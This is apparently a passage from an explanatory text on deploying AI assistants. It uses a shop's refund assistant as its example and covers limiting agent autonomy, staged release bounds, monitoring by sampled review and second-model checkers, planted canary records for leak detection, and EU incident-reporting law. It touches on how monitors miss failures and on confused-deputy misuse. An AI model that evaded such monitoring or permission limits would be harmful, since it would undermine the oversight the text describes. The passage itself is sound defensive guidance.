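*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) is the best account of how working teams handle this trade-off. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 other systems in production or in a pilot with real users.

Most of the agents had little freedom. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows in which people set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that investigated software faults could read the live system and write a report, but only an engineer could change anything. Another had exactly the permissions of the employee using it, a restriction that would have prevented the confused deputies in Slack.

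Teams also limited who could use the agents. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, and some interviewed teams released to their own staff first because mistakes would do less harm there and experts were available. Even agents that served outside customers usually helped an expert, who checked the output. Letting an assistant pay strangers without review is riskier than what these teams usually did.

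Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed for the study had no formal test set and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between versions. The study contains little about attackers, because the teams put correct answers ahead of security and mostly relied on the same restrictions for both. Yet 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

This evidence shows what teams do but does not prove that it works. Pan and colleagues studied systems that had reached users and did not compare the failure rates of confined and unconfined agents. Many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. The data are from April to November 2025, and teams may have given their agents more freedom since then as models have improved.

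### Opening the system a little at a time

In a staged release, a company opens a system to a small share of users and widens access as results come in. Testing with real customers solves most of the problem of made-up tests, and a failure affects fewer people. If the refund assistant fails 1% of the time, giving it 1% of the shop's conversations would produce about five failures a month, compared with 500 in a full release.

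By the rule of three, the stages of the shop's release would give these bounds:

| Share of customers | Conversations in a month | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail | Failures that rate would mean in a month at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.6% | 300 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.06% | 30 |

The shop has to choose the customers at random. If it invites volunteers, it will probably get people who like new technology and write clear messages. The bounds also cover only failures the shop notices. If its monitoring catches half of all failures, the bounds double to 1.2% and 0.12%.

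The bounds also don't apply to attackers, who may not have heard of the assistant while it handles only 500 conversations a month. They may also wait until every customer has access, because a flaw is worth more then. A first stage without attacks is therefore very weak evidence that none will come later.

Before it sees any results, a team should decide what would stop the release. The shop might agree to pause after a single leaked address or three wrong refunds in 500 conversations. Three failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.6%, or 775 failures a month at full scale. Without such a rule, a manager who has already announced the launch date can easily keep explaining away mistakes.

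### Watching for failures after launch

Monitoring works only if each failure leaves a sign that somebody checks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts an older engineering method to find these signs. For each way the system could fail, the team writes down the cause, the signal that would reveal the failure and the control that would prevent or limit it. The shop can catch wrong refund amounts by comparing every refund with the order price. A false promise that money will arrive the same day doesn't appear in those records, so someone has to read the conversations to find it.

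A clerk can review 200 randomly chosen conversations a week in less than seven hours, at two minutes each. If the assistant makes false promises in 1% of conversations, the first week's sample has an 87% chance of containing one. If it makes them in one conversation out of 1,000, the chance is only 18%, and the problem could easily last a month or more before the clerk sees it.

Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a second language model to help check answers. The model scores its confidence in each answer, and an expert checks those with low scores and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because the second model may give a high score to an answer containing a mistake it cannot detect.

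To detect leaks, the shop can plant false records, much as Dragos planted fake secrets in its prompts. It could invent a customer with an email address that appears nowhere else. Any message to that address would mean somebody had read the record. If the shop gives each supplier a different invented customer, it can also tell where the leak began. This method costs almost nothing but, like the Dragos experiment, it misses thieves who never use what they copied.

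### What the law requires after launch

The EU's AI Act also makes monitoring a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use. It must report a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that use the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about serious incidents.

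The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to track and report serious incidents since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

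An ordinary refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk. If the shop serves customers in the EU, the Act mainly requires it to make sure they know they are talking to an AI system. Europe's older data-protection law requires more. If the assistant gives Ana's address to a stranger, the shop generally has 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the authorities, unless the leak is unlikely to put her at risk. To do that, it needs records of what the assistant revealed and to whom.

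### Does early release teach more than testing?

Real users try things that testers do not, so a team could learn more from a week of live use than from another month of preparation. Mayor Adams used this argument to defend New York's chatbot, and the weaknesses of imagining harms in advance and testing with simulated customers support it.

How much a team learns from a release depends on how often the failure occurs. Suppose the shop gives the assistant 500 live conversations. If the assistant wrongly pays out $40 in 1% of them, the shop loses about $200 and will almost certainly discover the problem, which is a good bargain. If each conversation also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak that does $3 million of damage, the expected damage over the 500 conversations is $15,000, and there is a 99.5% chance that no leak happens and the shop learns nothing about the risk.

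Teams can learn a lot from early release when failures are frequent, minor, visible and easy to reverse, and when the people who suffer them have agreed to take part. A shop's early version that only tells customers where their parcels are might meet these conditions, once the shop has checked that it doesn't show them other people's orders. MyCity did not meet them, because users could not easily spot its wrong answers, and the workers and tenants those answers could harm had not agreed to take part.

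The shop can also test the assistant on real requests without letting it decide any of them. Clerks already answer thousands of customers, so the assistant could draft a decision on each request while a clerk makes the real one. After 5,000 requests, the shop could compare the two sets of decisions and look into every disagreement. It would still not know how customers behave when the assistant itself replies, but it would have seen requests involving gift cards, neighbours and Portuguese before the assistant could pay anyone.
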